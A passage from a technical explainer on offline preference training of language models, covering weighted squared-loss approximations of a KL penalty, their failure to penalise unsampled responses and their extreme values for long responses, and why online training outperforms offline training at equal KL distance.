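In a test with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction of the squared term's gradient with that of the true KL penalty's gradient. With weights, the two directions stayed closely aligned for $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1, but without weights they diverged quickly as $\beta$ became small and could even oppose each other. Nguyen and colleagues also report that, on language models, the method reduced over-optimisation, particularly at low $\beta$, and outperformed other regularised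 methods.

The weights can slow a policy's drift but give no information about the responses it drifts toward. The weight on the pair is 0.59 for the near policy and 0.006 for the far policy. If training treats the weight as a fixed multiplier, the pair has almost no further effect on the far policy. This prevents more damage, but no term lowers the probability of the uncovered response, because the dataset contains no sample of it. The weights can also become extreme for long responses. If both responses lose 20 nats of log-probability, the weight is about $4\times10^{-18}$.

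Better control of KL also seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Tang and colleagues found that online policies generally performed better than offline ones at the same distance from the reference. At a given distance, online training seems to have moved probability to better responses. That depends on the labels for its fresh samples as well as on the size of the KL penalty.
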